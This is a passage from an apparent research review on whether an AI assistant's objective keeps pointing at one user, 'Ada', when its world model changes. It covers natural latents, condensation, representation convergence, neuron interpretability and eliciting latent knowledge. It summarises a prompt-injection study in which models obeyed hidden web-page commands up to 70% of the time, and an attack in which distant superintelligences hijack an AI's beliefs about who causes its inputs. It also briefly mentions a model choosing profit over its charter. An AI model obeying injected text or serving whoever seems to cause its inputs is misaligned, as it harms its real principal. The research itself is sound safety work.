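The assistant still has to act on what Ada wants today, and whether that is a natural latent depends on which observations it compares. Suppose it compares two messages she sent ten minutes apart, and her mood stays the same over that time with a probability of 0.999. The redundancy error for identity and mood together falls from 0.47 bits to about 0.01. Over a short enough period, what she wants is almost as natural a latent as who she is. If the messages are two weeks apart, the first mood gives almost no information about the second, and the mediation error for identity alone falls to about 0.001 bits. Wentworth and Lorell make the general point that when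 part of a system stays fixed over some period and the rest gets thoroughly mixed up, the fixed part is a natural latent between the beginning and the end.

This assumes that Ada's messages reveal her mood. Another commenter on *Natural Latents* thinks the remaining difficulty is that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine. If Ada hides how unhappy she is from everyone she writes to, no two messages will reveal it, and the theorem doesn't apply.

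### A little noise

The example also assumed that each day's messages reveal the writer with certainty. Suppose that, 1% of the time, Tuesday's messages come from someone picked at random from the 1,024. Any pair of writers is now possible, so nothing informative can be worked out with certainty from either day alone. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* shows the same abrupt loss with a single shared bit. With 1% noise, the two observations still share 0.955 bits, but the part that can be extracted with certainty from either one drops from one bit to zero.

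Exact natural latents are therefore rare in practice, so the theory depends on its error bounds. For Ada, these are reassuringly small. If we ignore moods, Tuesday's messages leave about 0.18 of the original 10 bits of uncertainty about who wrote on Monday, so any new latent that mediates exactly will leave at most about that much.

The guarantee is weaker for traits that vary continuously, such as how much Ada values quiet. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* considers two measurements that follow a joint bell curve. A latent that explains all of their agreement has a redundancy error for each measurement, which rises toward half a bit as the measurements become more alike and drops to zero only when they are identical. The same half bit appears with a loaded die. If two people watch separate, equally long runs of rolls, pooling the runs doubles the sample and halves the variance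 of either person's estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the runs are. Accepting a little unexplained agreement lowers the redundancy error, but for nearly identical measurements the best balance still leaves about a fifth of a bit of each.

Half a bit is harmless when the question is which of 1,024 people is writing and the evidence clearly favors one of them. It matters more for an objective that depends on exactly how much Ada values quiet, because the old and new models will have slightly different versions of the trait and neither will be the true one.

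### When the new model predicts better

The assumption that both models make the same predictions is a more serious problem. AI systems usually adopt new models that predict better than the old ones. In Ada's assistant, the old and new models make different predictions about the messages her brother sends on Saturday nights.

The assumption only requires the models to agree about X₁ and X₂. They might agree about Ada's weekday emails and disagree about Saturday nights. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) proves that models with nearly the same predictions may not have nearly the same natural latents.

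The counterexample uses a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. X₁ is the message that goes in and X₂ is what comes out. In one scenario, P₀, the channel works and the output is an exact copy of the input. In the other, Q₀, it is broken and the output is a fresh string of random bits. The two models are mixtures of these scenarios:

P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) × P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ × Q₀

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ × P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) × Q₀

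Model P assigns a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁵ to the channel being broken, and model Q assigns about the same probability to it working.

The post measures the disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used, but in bits. P gives each matching pair of input and output strings a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and Q gives it about 2⁻⁵⁰ times as much, so the divergence of Q from P is about 50 bits. The divergence is also about 50 bits in the other direction, because P gives any mismatched pair 2⁻⁵⁰ times the probability that Q does. Fifty bits isn't much in a system with two million bits. It is the evidence we would get from 50 heads in a row about whether a coin was fair or had two heads.

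Under P, the message is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and the output determines it except in the tiny fraction of cases where the channel is broken. Its redundancy error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or a billionth of a bit. Under Q, the input and output share almost no information, so an empty latent is natural, with a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. The two latents differ by a million bits of information, even though both are natural almost exactly.

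In Ada's case, the old model could be one in which a single person is almost certainly behind the account, so a million bits of detail about Monday's writer also apply to Tuesday's. In the new model, the account almost certainly belongs to a call center where a different stranger types each day. "The person behind the account" is a detailed concept in the old model but refers to no single person in the new one, and 50 bits of evidence are enough to move from the old model to the new one.

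This may not be a flaw. One commenter compares it to a short neuroscience paper that decides between two theories of the brain, after which researchers rightly think in different terms. If the account really belonged to a call center, we would want the assistant to stop believing in a single writer. The same commenter suggests that a realistic agent would keep both scenarios in mind, each with its own latents, and work out which one it was in, much as people do with two incompatible hypotheses. The commenter also doubts that two agents with slightly different training data would differ the way P and Q do.

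These replies make the counterexample less alarming, but they don't restore the guarantee. Even if two models' predictions differ by only a few dozen bits, developers still can't conclude that Ada carries over from one to the other.

One repair researchers have tried is to construct the latent by resampling, which means redrawing each observation at random from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the two models then still disagree about which value the latent probably has, but they agree to within about 100 bits about what each value implies for the message. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for latents of this kind, but the bound gets weaker as the number of variables grows. Another repair replaces probabilities with the shortest computer programs that reproduce the data. *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* uses this approach to explain how a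 customer and a bartender who each compress their own experience could end up with roughly the same categories of drinks. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, the researchers reply that the version with programs tolerates small disagreements, but concede that the version with probabilities doesn't.

### Finding Ada in the new model

If all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that some function maps the new latent to the old one, but it doesn't provide the function or limit how long it takes to compute. For example, the old objective may refer to person number 417, while the new model may have the same 1,024 people in a different order and with far more detail about each.

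Because both models agree about the messages, developers could use them to match the models' concepts. They could give both models a message that the old one attributes to number 417 and see how the new one represents its writer.

Choosing between concepts is harder. Ada's messages support many natural latents besides Ada. Her account is one, since any message reveals which account it came from. Her employer and the language she writes in may be others. Any of these can carry over perfectly, so an objective that referred to the account by mistake would keep referring to it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a similar problem in human conversation, where people still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents over which parts of the world. Naturalness narrows down the candidates for "the operator", perhaps from billions to dozens, but it gives no reason to prefer Ada to her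 account.

The theorem also assumes that both agents divide the observations in the same way. This seems safe enough if the observations are divided into days or messages, because the assistant's inputs keep their format when its model changes. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, the researchers answer a question about applying the theory to actual AI systems. They reply that anyone who tries to apply it directly to language models is probably very confused, and that they are working on the underlying theory first.

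### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a model of Ada needs many, including who she is, what she is working on this month and how she feels today. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation handles many latents at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. For every visitor, a clerk must fetch all the notebooks with a relevant tag. The aim is to arrange the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible.

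Ordinary compression would squeeze everything into one short but unreadable file, and the clerk would have to fetch all of it for every visitor. Condensation rewards an arrangement in which each piece of information is stored once, with exactly the tags it needs. In the version with probabilities, the notebooks are latent variables, and the questions are about what Eisenstat calls the given variables. The cost of a set of questions A is the conditioned score:

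score(A) = Σ H(Λₛ | all latents above Λₛ)

The sum covers every latent whose tags, S, include at least one question in A. The latents "above" Λₛ are those with all of its tags and at least one more. Whenever the clerk fetches Λₛ, the clerk also fetches those, so Λₛ only has to contain what they leave out. The score can't be lower than the total information in the answers, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every possible set of questions.

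Take four messages from the same writer, two from a day in March and two from a day in June. Each message again reveals one of 1,024 people and one of two moods. This time, moods last all day, and the mood in March says nothing about the mood in June. The table gives the number of bits a clerk has to read under three arrangements:

| Question about | Minimum | Each message stored whole | Identity shared, a mood stored with each message | Identity shared, one mood shared per day |
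|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Both March messages | 11 | 22 | 12 | 11 |
| One from March, one from June | 12 | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| All four messages | 12 | 44 | 14 | 12 |

The last arrangement is perfect. It can represent both who Ada is and how she felt on each day, whereas a single natural latent over all four messages has to leave out her moods.

Condensation also reproduces the errors from the Monday and Tuesday example. If a clerk shares the identity and stores the moods separately, answering a question about both days takes 12 bits when 11.47 would be enough. The extra 0.53 bits are the mediation error. If the clerk files Monday's mood with the identity instead, answering a question about Tuesday alone takes 11.47 bits when 11 would be enough, and the extra 0.47 bits are the redundancy error. A natural latent is the special case of condensation in which a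 single latent contains everything the observations share.

Eisenstat's agreement theorem states that any two perfect condensations of the same variables correspond to each other. For any set of tags, the latent with those tags and all the latents above it together contain the same information in both condensations, though single latents do not always match. If the scores are only nearly perfect, the correspondence is approximate, and some of the information may be in neighboring latents.

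For example, one model might record the March mood as "sociable" or "wants to be left alone", while another might record whether the writer was in their usual mood. If Ada is usually sociable and Ben usually isn't, "usual" means opposite things for them. Both models are perfect condensations, and you can work out either one's entry from the other's if you know who is writing. Without knowing that, you can't tell from "usual" whether the writer wanted company. In the second model, a pointer to what Ada wants would therefore have to go through a pointer to Ada.

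### Where condensation fails

Some sets of questions have no perfect condensation, because no arrangement of notebooks reaches the minimum amount of reading for every subset of the questions. Suppose Ada and Ben each flip a coin to decide whether to go to a party, and visitors can ask whether Ada is going, whether Ben is going, and whether they made the same choice. Any two answers determine the third, so all three together contain two bits. If a clerk keeps a separate notebook for each question, answering all three requires reading three bits. The clerk can avoid this by dropping the third notebook and adding its tag to the other two, but must then read two bits to answer the third question alone, when one would be enough.

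Demski raises other doubts about condensation as a model of thinking. The clerks can do any amount of calculation without penalty, and the rule that they must fetch every notebook with a matching tag seems artificial, although the results depend on it. Like natural latents, condensation also starts from variables that both agents recognize. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski explains that the agents only have to agree that these variables exist, not on every question about them. But somebody has to choose the variables, and if the questions are all about the account, a good condensation will have a latent for the account and may have none for Ada.

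The theory describes what a good arrangement looks like but not how to find one. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) made a first attempt to compute the score for concepts taken from small language models, including GPT-2. A sparse autoencoder extracts such concepts by breaking a network's activity into many features that are mostly switched off. On the openings of children's stories, these features scored better than those from an older statistical method, which in turn beat random ones. On a task where the model had to recognize which of 50 words it was seeing again, the older method scored better. These results suggest that the score responds to real differences between ways of extracting concepts. Kirchner stresses that the experiments didn't test the agreement theorem, and proposes training two autoencoders from different random starting points to see whether they find the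 same concepts.

### Concepts without a clear scale

Few real systems can meet the perfect standard, so Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for weaker conditions under which two models would still agree. One candidate, almost perfect condensation, requires among other things that anyone who sees enough of the observations a latent contributes to can nearly work out its value. In a toy example with a bag of loaded dice, each observation is the total of two rolls from different dice. One total gives little information about either die, but enough totals reveal how each die is loaded.

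Two such models match more closely when their latents are well separated, which roughly means that no two latents contribute to nearly the same observations. If both models are well separated, their latents should match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If neither is, we can still expect to work out each latent in one model from a small set of latents in the other. Eisenstat describes these results without writing out the proofs, and considers the definition long and somewhat arbitrary.

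Counting observations can also be misleading. The colors of a hundred points crowded together reveal less about an object's shape than those of a hundred scattered points, and a hundred messages that Ada sent in one evening reveal less about her than a hundred spread over a year. Eisenstat therefore suggests replacing the count with a more flexible test of whether a sample covers enough of what the latent affects, such as requiring an observation near every part of it. It isn't yet clear where such a test should come from, and two models that used different tests might not agree.

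The hardest cases have structure at every scale. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall shape and another the shape of a branch. If the branch is tiny, the two latents are well separated, because we can work out the tree's shape without looking at the branch. We can't do that if the branch makes up a third of the tree. A magnet near its critical temperature is an extreme example. Large regions that point one way contain smaller regions that point the other way, and those contain still smaller regions that point the first way. Eisenstat leaves open what the agreement theorem implies for such a system.

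A simpler example is a random walk, a number that goes up or down by a fixed amount at each step. One model might summarize it by recording its value halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another might divide the walk at slightly different points. Both summaries are legitimate. No entry in one exactly matches an entry in the other, but we can estimate any entry fairly confidently from a few entries in the other model.

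Ada's wants may be more like the random walk than the moods in the table. Her mood changes over hours, her plans over weeks and her tastes over years, with no obvious gap between these timescales. If the old model had an entry for what she wanted in the spring, and the new model divided her year at different points, the assistant would have to reconstruct that entry from two or three of the new ones. Her identity doesn't drift like this from week to week, so it is more likely to match a single entry.

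## Do present AI systems represent people in a stable way?

An assistant like Ada's would probably run on a neural network such as a language model, so researchers can test the theory on existing networks. A network represents each piece of text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it computes layer by layer. None of these numbers is labeled "Ada", so researchers have to infer what the network represents from patterns in them.

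### Do different networks learn the same representations?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. If this is right, developers could expect the representations in the assistant's next model to resemble those in its current one.

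One way to test the hypothesis is to give a vision network 1,001 pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture, researchers list the ten others with the most similar activations. They do the same for its caption and count how many items appear on both lists. Two unrelated networks would still share some neighbors by chance:

expected overlap = k / (n − 1)

Here k is the length of the lists and n is the number of pictures, so the expected overlap is 10 / 1,000, or 1%.

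Other measures compare how two networks arrange the whole collection. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 for a perfect match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that chance has a much larger effect on these scores. In a large enough sample, doubling the width of the networks' layers roughly doubles the CKA score that unrelated networks would get. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so larger networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. Both effects make larger networks look more alike, which is what the hypothesis predicts.

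To correct for this, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded nearly all the shuffled scores. Most of the convergence in the measures of overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still matched on which items were neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

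Later work disputes how much survives the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that vision and language models still link items in similar ways across the whole collection, and that this similarity generally grows with capacity. The similarity is much weaker under measures that also require the distances to match. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the studies disagree partly because their measures set different standards. The original hypothesis claims similarity by the strictest standard, but its evidence comes from one of the weakest, shared neighbors. The same paper shows that correcting for the search over layers can remove signs of overall convergence, so whether models converge overall is still open.

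Shared neighbors may be enough to find the concept of a bridge in a new model, but they are less useful for finding Ada. Suppose she and her brother Ben write about the same family and the same landlord, so they share eight of their ten nearest neighbors. If seven of Ada's old neighbors are still close to her in the new model, seven of them could easily be close to Ben too. Developers then couldn't use the overlap to tell which sibling is Ada. The published scores are also averages over large collections, so two networks could score very well even if Ada and Ben were swapped between them.

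Philosophers call a related worry the disjunction problem. If an internal state responds to both Ada and a skilled impersonator, it could represent Ada or anyone who writes like her. The states of two networks could match perfectly even if both represented anyone who writes like Ada. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot settle such questions, and that researchers should look at how a network uses its representations in a task.

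*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, suggests that networks may differ most in how they use what they represent. The models agreed mainly in the layers that process the input, before they reached a decision, and they agreed most on hard problems that they got wrong. Untrained networks had an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Since an untrained network has learned nothing about the world, a high CKA score alone is poor evidence that two networks share a concept.

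Most of this research concerns networks that process pictures or text. Ada's assistant also has to predict what its own actions will do, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

### Two copies of the same person

Even a single network can represent the same thing twice. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) gave language models several complete copies of their vocabulary. With two copies, "apple" had two unrelated code numbers, and each stretch of training text used one set of codes or the other. The grammar and facts were the same in both, so a model could have learned them once and applied them to both sets.

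The models mostly learned everything separately for each copy. They needed more training to reach a given accuracy, and their accuracy leveled off at a lower value. This penalty grew with the number of copies in models with between about one million and one billion parameters. In one case, a model with eight copies took five times as many training steps as a model with one.

Howe and Wingate then added passages that appeared first in one code and then in another. The models quickly learned to translate between the codes almost perfectly, but most still stored everything separately. The passages did help some models with eight copies, though at a billion parameters they helped only once they made up half of the training data. When the researchers gave each word the same starting values in every copy, the penalty from having multiple copies disappeared. This shows that a better solution existed,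 but ordinary training didn't find it from a random start.

Another of their experiments involved people. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 individuals with birth dates, birthplaces and employers, and trained small models on their biographies:

| Training data | Facts recalled in biographies |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Biographies and questions, with a separate vocabulary for each | 51.5% |
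| Biographies and questions, with one vocabulary | 18.8% |

The questions covered the same facts about the same 15,000 people as the biographies, and models trained on the questions answered nearly all of them correctly. But adding the questions to the training data made the models much worse at completing the biographies. The models did worse when the two formats shared a vocabulary than when each had its own, because both formats had to fit in the same limited space.

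Howe and Wingate used models with only 35 million parameters and chose the number of people so that it would fill the models' capacity. The effect might disappear in larger models. But they also cite research in which leading language models could complete many facts in encyclopedia-style text and then failed to produce them when asked a question.

Ada's assistant reads her emails and hears her on the phone. It could form one representation of Ada from her emails and a separate one from her calls. If its objective referred only to the first, Ada could phone to cancel an instruction and the assistant might carry it out anyway. Training the assistant to match her emails to her calls might not solve this, since Howe and Wingate's models learned to translate without merging what they had stored.

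### What language models represent about their users

Most people are too obscure for a language model to have learned much about them in training. The model therefore has to build most of its representation of Ada from the current conversation and any notes it has kept.

Researchers often look for a model's representation of its user with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open language model. The probes were right 91% to 98% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that Llama builds an internal model of its user.

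*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well a classifier could do this without a language model. The classifier used only the words and letter sequences in the users' messages, and it was also right 91% to 98% of the time. Some of the original probes were slightly more accurate, but the education probe was less accurate, as were all the probes that Chen and colleagues designed for steering the model. The language model may still have represented its users, but showing that would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the answer. Similarly, a probe that seems to detect Ada might detect only her habit of signing off with "A."

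Steering is a more demanding test than reading. Researchers change a network's activations and see whether its output changes as expected. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) uses both methods. It compresses the activations of three open language models into a shorter "user vector" and reads 13 user attributes from it almost as well as from the full activations. To steer a model from one value of an attribute to another, the researchers subtract the average vector for the first value from the average for the second and add the difference to the activations. They compare the effect with that of a random vector.

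But a list of attributes describes a type of user, and many people can fit it. If Ada has a cousin of the same age, gender and education, these vectors could describe both women accurately without distinguishing them.

### Translating activations into text

A probe can only look for properties that its designer thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool built at Anthropic. One language model translates activations from the model being studied into a short text, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. The researchers train both to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The translations sometimes include traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model being studied could infer from context.

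The tool helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The translations suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user was "really" a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training data that paired English translations of prompts with replies in the original language. The model had posited a latent variable, the user's first language, from very little evidence, and this variable affected its behavior.

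Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the translations describe something the model uses. Claude was writing a couplet, and the translation indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the translation to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the rhyme changed about half the time.

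The translations can also contain false details. They usually get the theme of a text right, but for a passage about a royal dynasty, they may name a king who doesn't appear in it. That is a serious flaw if the goal is to identify one individual. Ada's developers might get a translation that correctly refers to someone in her family but names the wrong sibling.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was shifting its focus toward near-term safety work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more important to inspect their activations directly. Lindsey considers translating activations into text a promising approach. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this approach, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

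### Who is speaking?

An assistant also has to distinguish its user's instructions from everything else it reads. Language models receive all their text as a single stream, with labels marking which parts come from the user, the developer, or a tool such as a web browser.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these labels. They put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained probes to identify the label from the model's activations, so the probes couldn't rely on wording. They then applied the probes to 200 real conversations. When they relabeled the users' messages as tool output, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, across the four models, that the text came from the user. The models evidently represented text that sounded like a user much as they represented text labeled as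 the user's.

This affected the models' behavior. In 1,000 trials with commands hidden in web pages, the model obeyed 2% of the commands it represented as least like a user's words and 70% of those it represented as most like them. The labels for developers' instructions had a similar weakness. The later an instruction came in the text, the less the model represented it as coming from the developer, and adding the correct label made no difference. A line that names Ada as the principal might therefore have less effect near the end of a long set of instructions.

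These experiments covered models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But a model that tracked the labels perfectly could still mistake Ben for Ada. When he types on her laptop, his words are correctly labeled as the user's, because he is the user at that moment even though he isn't the principal.

### Neurons and features in larger models

If developers found the part of a network that represents Ada, they would want to know whether it still represents her after more training or in a bigger network.

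Many researchers have looked for concepts in the features that sparse autoencoders extract, as Kirchner did to compute condensation scores. The researcher chooses how many features the autoencoder can learn. With a larger number, one feature often divides into several narrower ones, called feature splitting. A feature for Ada might become one for Ada at work and another for Ada with her friends, even though the network had not changed. An objective written in terms of the original feature would then need translating only because someone had used a larger autoencoder.

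Researchers turned to such tools because individual neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a network's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B and another 7% have two related jobs. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included.

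If neurons are this readable, developers have a better chance of finding a concept, but the concept may not stay the same. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This refinement is fairly orderly. Similarly, a small assistant might have one neuron for everyone in Ada's household, and a larger one might have a neuron for each person. Developers would still have to move the objective to the right person's neuron.

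Neurons also change during training. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Each step makes sense, but a label given early in training would be wrong by the end. Another neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to campaign hats and people connected with him. A neuron for Ada might likewise respond weakly to Ben. That would do little harm if developers used the neuron only to find mentions of her, but it could do more harm if an assistant tried to activate the neuron as much as possible.

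*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a technical companion to the essay, supports its general picture, finding that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly. But its sparsity figures come from a single model, as the pseudonymous critic inneratom-ai points out. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A developer tracing what a large model does with Ada's name may therefore have far more neurons to follow than in a small one, even if each is easy to read.

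Anthropic researchers reached similar conclusions about individual neurons by looking at what each one adds to a model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A direction that represents Ada in one layer may therefore also represent her in many others.

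In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the name "John" when the model answers a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, and does the same for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron is readable, but it represents a name, so a developer looking for one particular John could easily pick it by mistake.

The most direct evidence on further training, or finetuning, comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, in which Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in several finetuned models with the same neuron in the original. They conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. If that holds for representations of people, a representation of Ada could survive a routine update.

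The problem is harder when developers train a successor from scratch. Neuron 2,760 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 2,760 in another, so developers can't simply copy a probe. They would have to train a new one or find a map between the two networks' activations. The tool that translates activations into text has the same limitation, because its two halves start as copies of the model it reads. But its output is in English, so developers could at least compare its descriptions of Ada from the old model and the new one.

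### Present, stable and attached to an objective

A model can have a concept of Ada that isn't stable, and even if the concept is stable, the model's objective may not refer to it. Showing that the concept exists, that it is stable, and that the objective refers to it therefore requires different evidence.

To show that the concept is present, developers need to rule out simpler explanations, as the study of wording did for users' attributes. They could also wrongly conclude that the concept is absent. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and found that most appear to hide it instead. Similarly, an assistant that no longer mentioned Ada might still represent her.

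The evidence that representations are stable is strongest within one network and its finetuned versions, and it mostly concerns general concepts. Researchers still disagree about how much of the overall arrangement of concepts carries over between separately trained networks. It is even less clear whether a concept of one ordinary person would carry over.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that an objective is attached to the concept. Shone and Dunlap's finetuned models included some that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. If finetuning mostly reuses existing neurons, a model can keep its concepts and still come to use them very differently. Steering experiments such as the rabbit and the mouse show that a representation affects what a model writes next. But for Ada, we would need to know that the assistant acts for her sake, across many tasks and when someone else is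 giving the orders. The model that chose profit even though it could recite its charter shows that a model can know about something without pursuing it.

None of these studies tracks a pointer to one individual through a change of model, though other studies may have. These results therefore don't show whether the assistant would still serve Ada after such a change. Researchers could test this with Howe and Wingate's invented people by training an assistant to serve one of the 15,000, changing how it represents them all, and seeing whose instructions it follows. In the existing experiment, the models only had to recall facts about these people.

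## How could the right person be found again, and the result checked?

Instead of storing Ada's location in the assistant's world model, developers could write a program that searches the model for her, and run it again each time the model changes. Arbital's article on ontology identification discusses this approach for diamonds. If the search works, it doesn't matter that Ada is entry 417 in one model and entry 90,212 in the next.

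The program needs a model in a format it can read, and AIXI's hypotheses aren't in one. Arbital suggests restricting the AI to a language of objects, causes and categories that its programmers understand. They could then list the categories in any model the AI built. The hope is that the simplest model that predicts well will already contain diamond as one of those categories.

A model can be unreadable even if it is written in a restricted language. A dynamic Bayesian network, for example, records how each variable depends on others from one moment to the next, which makes it easy to trace what caused an observation. But it can also simulate other programs, and the search would fail if the best network simulated an unreadable one. The neural network behind Ada's assistant wouldn't use a readable language at all, so developers would first have to extract objects and causes from its activations.

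### Searching for Ada

A program could look for the person by searching the AI's model for something that matches a description. Arbital sketches such a description for carbon: an object made of six things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, that shares things of the first kind with four similar neighbors. A program could use it to find diamonds even if we couldn't understand the model's labels for electrons and protons. We have no description that precise for Ada. One loose enough to fit her after a stroke would also fit other people, and a detailed one would also fit a skilled impersonator.

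Alternatively, the program could trace the causes of the assistant's inputs, whose format stays the same. A text message from Ada has a long chain of causes, including the phone network, her thumb, her decision to write, and the letter from her landlord that prompted it. The program needs a rule for where to stop. Stopping at the nearest agent would skip the network and the thumb, but would require a test for agents.

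*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) describes a system's behavior both as a fixed response to inputs and as the pursuit of a goal, then uses Bayes' rule to determine which description is more probable. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions had different effects. Suppose the assistant started ignoring every message containing the word "please". Ada would soon stop using the word, but her automatic holiday reply would keep using it. This second test would pick out Ada and not the automatic reply, but it would also pick out Ben.

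*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a series of research notes, narrows the search to agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. The proposal relies on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a decision theory in which each hypothesis about the universe can have its own physical ontology. The theory uses a mathematical step called the bridge transform to work out which programs the universe runs under a given hypothesis. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* has since removed the theory's biggest limitation, a restriction on preferences that was a poor fit for human ones.

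To decide whether a program is an agent, the AI measures how well it pursues some goal U:

g = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well on U)

If one random policy in 1,024 would serve Ada's goal as well as her own behavior does, g is 10 bits. The AI then subtracts the length of the shortest description of the goal from g, because otherwise a table would count as a highly capable agent whose goal was to be exactly that table. This may not be enough. One commenter points out that, over a long enough record of actions, the best-scoring goal for a person could be "do exactly what this brain does", in which case the AI would have found Ada but learned nothing about what she wants.

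For Ada's assistant, the output would be a list of agents with an estimate of each one's goals. The list would include Ada, the engineers and perhaps Ben, who could have ruined the laptop. Kosoy would choose the agent in closest causal contact with the AI around the time it started. That is probably Ada, unless Ben set up the assistant for her.

Kosoy defines the user as she was before the AI existed, so the AI gains nothing by changing her. But the AI would then permanently serve Ada as she was at that time. One weakness Kosoy lists is that a confident AI would defer to its users only as much as their original goals required. Demski discusses the alternative of always serving the person as she is now, so anything that changes her can also change the AI's goal.

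### The simulation objection

Tracing causes makes the objective depend on what the AI believes about where its inputs come from. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes how a superintelligence elsewhere in the universe could exploit this dependence. Christiano had noticed the problem earlier.

The superintelligence could simulate so many copies of the assistant that the assistant couldn't tell whether it was one of them. If the assistant believes there are 999 simulated copies of it for every real one, all receiving the same messages, it should assign only a 0.1% probability to a real Ada typing them. The superintelligence is then the most probable cause of those messages, so an assistant that serves whoever causes its inputs would serve the superintelligence instead of Ada.

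The superintelligence may not have to run the simulations, because the damage comes from the assistant's beliefs about the superintelligence. Yudkowsky also calls this attack probable environment hacking. It requires an AI that reasons about the physical causes of its inputs and whose goals change with its conclusions. The AI must also expect distant superintelligences to want influence over our future, and expect them to choose as if their decisions were linked to its predictions of them. An AI that can't model such minds is safe from the attack.

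Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* therefore recommends that the first advanced AIs not think about aliens, since no known task for them requires it. This may be hard to arrange, because a capable AI could start thinking about aliens just by wondering why we have never seen any. Kosoy considers an "atheist prior" that would rule out simulations from the start, but expects it to be very difficult in practice. Kosoy's protocol would also discard any hypothesis in which one of the AI's creators is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Yudkowsky suggests adding a check based on a direct input, such as a switch that Ada can press, because no distant mind controls whether she presses it.

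### Asking the AI whether it has found her

Suppose a search returns an entry, and the developers want to know whether it refers to Ada. The easiest check, asking the assistant, may not work. ARC pointed out that when a system knows something we don't, we have no sure way of getting it to tell us. ARC named this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and describes its core as learning a map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which makes it closely related to ontology identification.

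In ARC's setup, a predictor learns to predict observations, and a reporter answers questions by reading the predictor's internal state. People train the reporter on questions whose answers they know.

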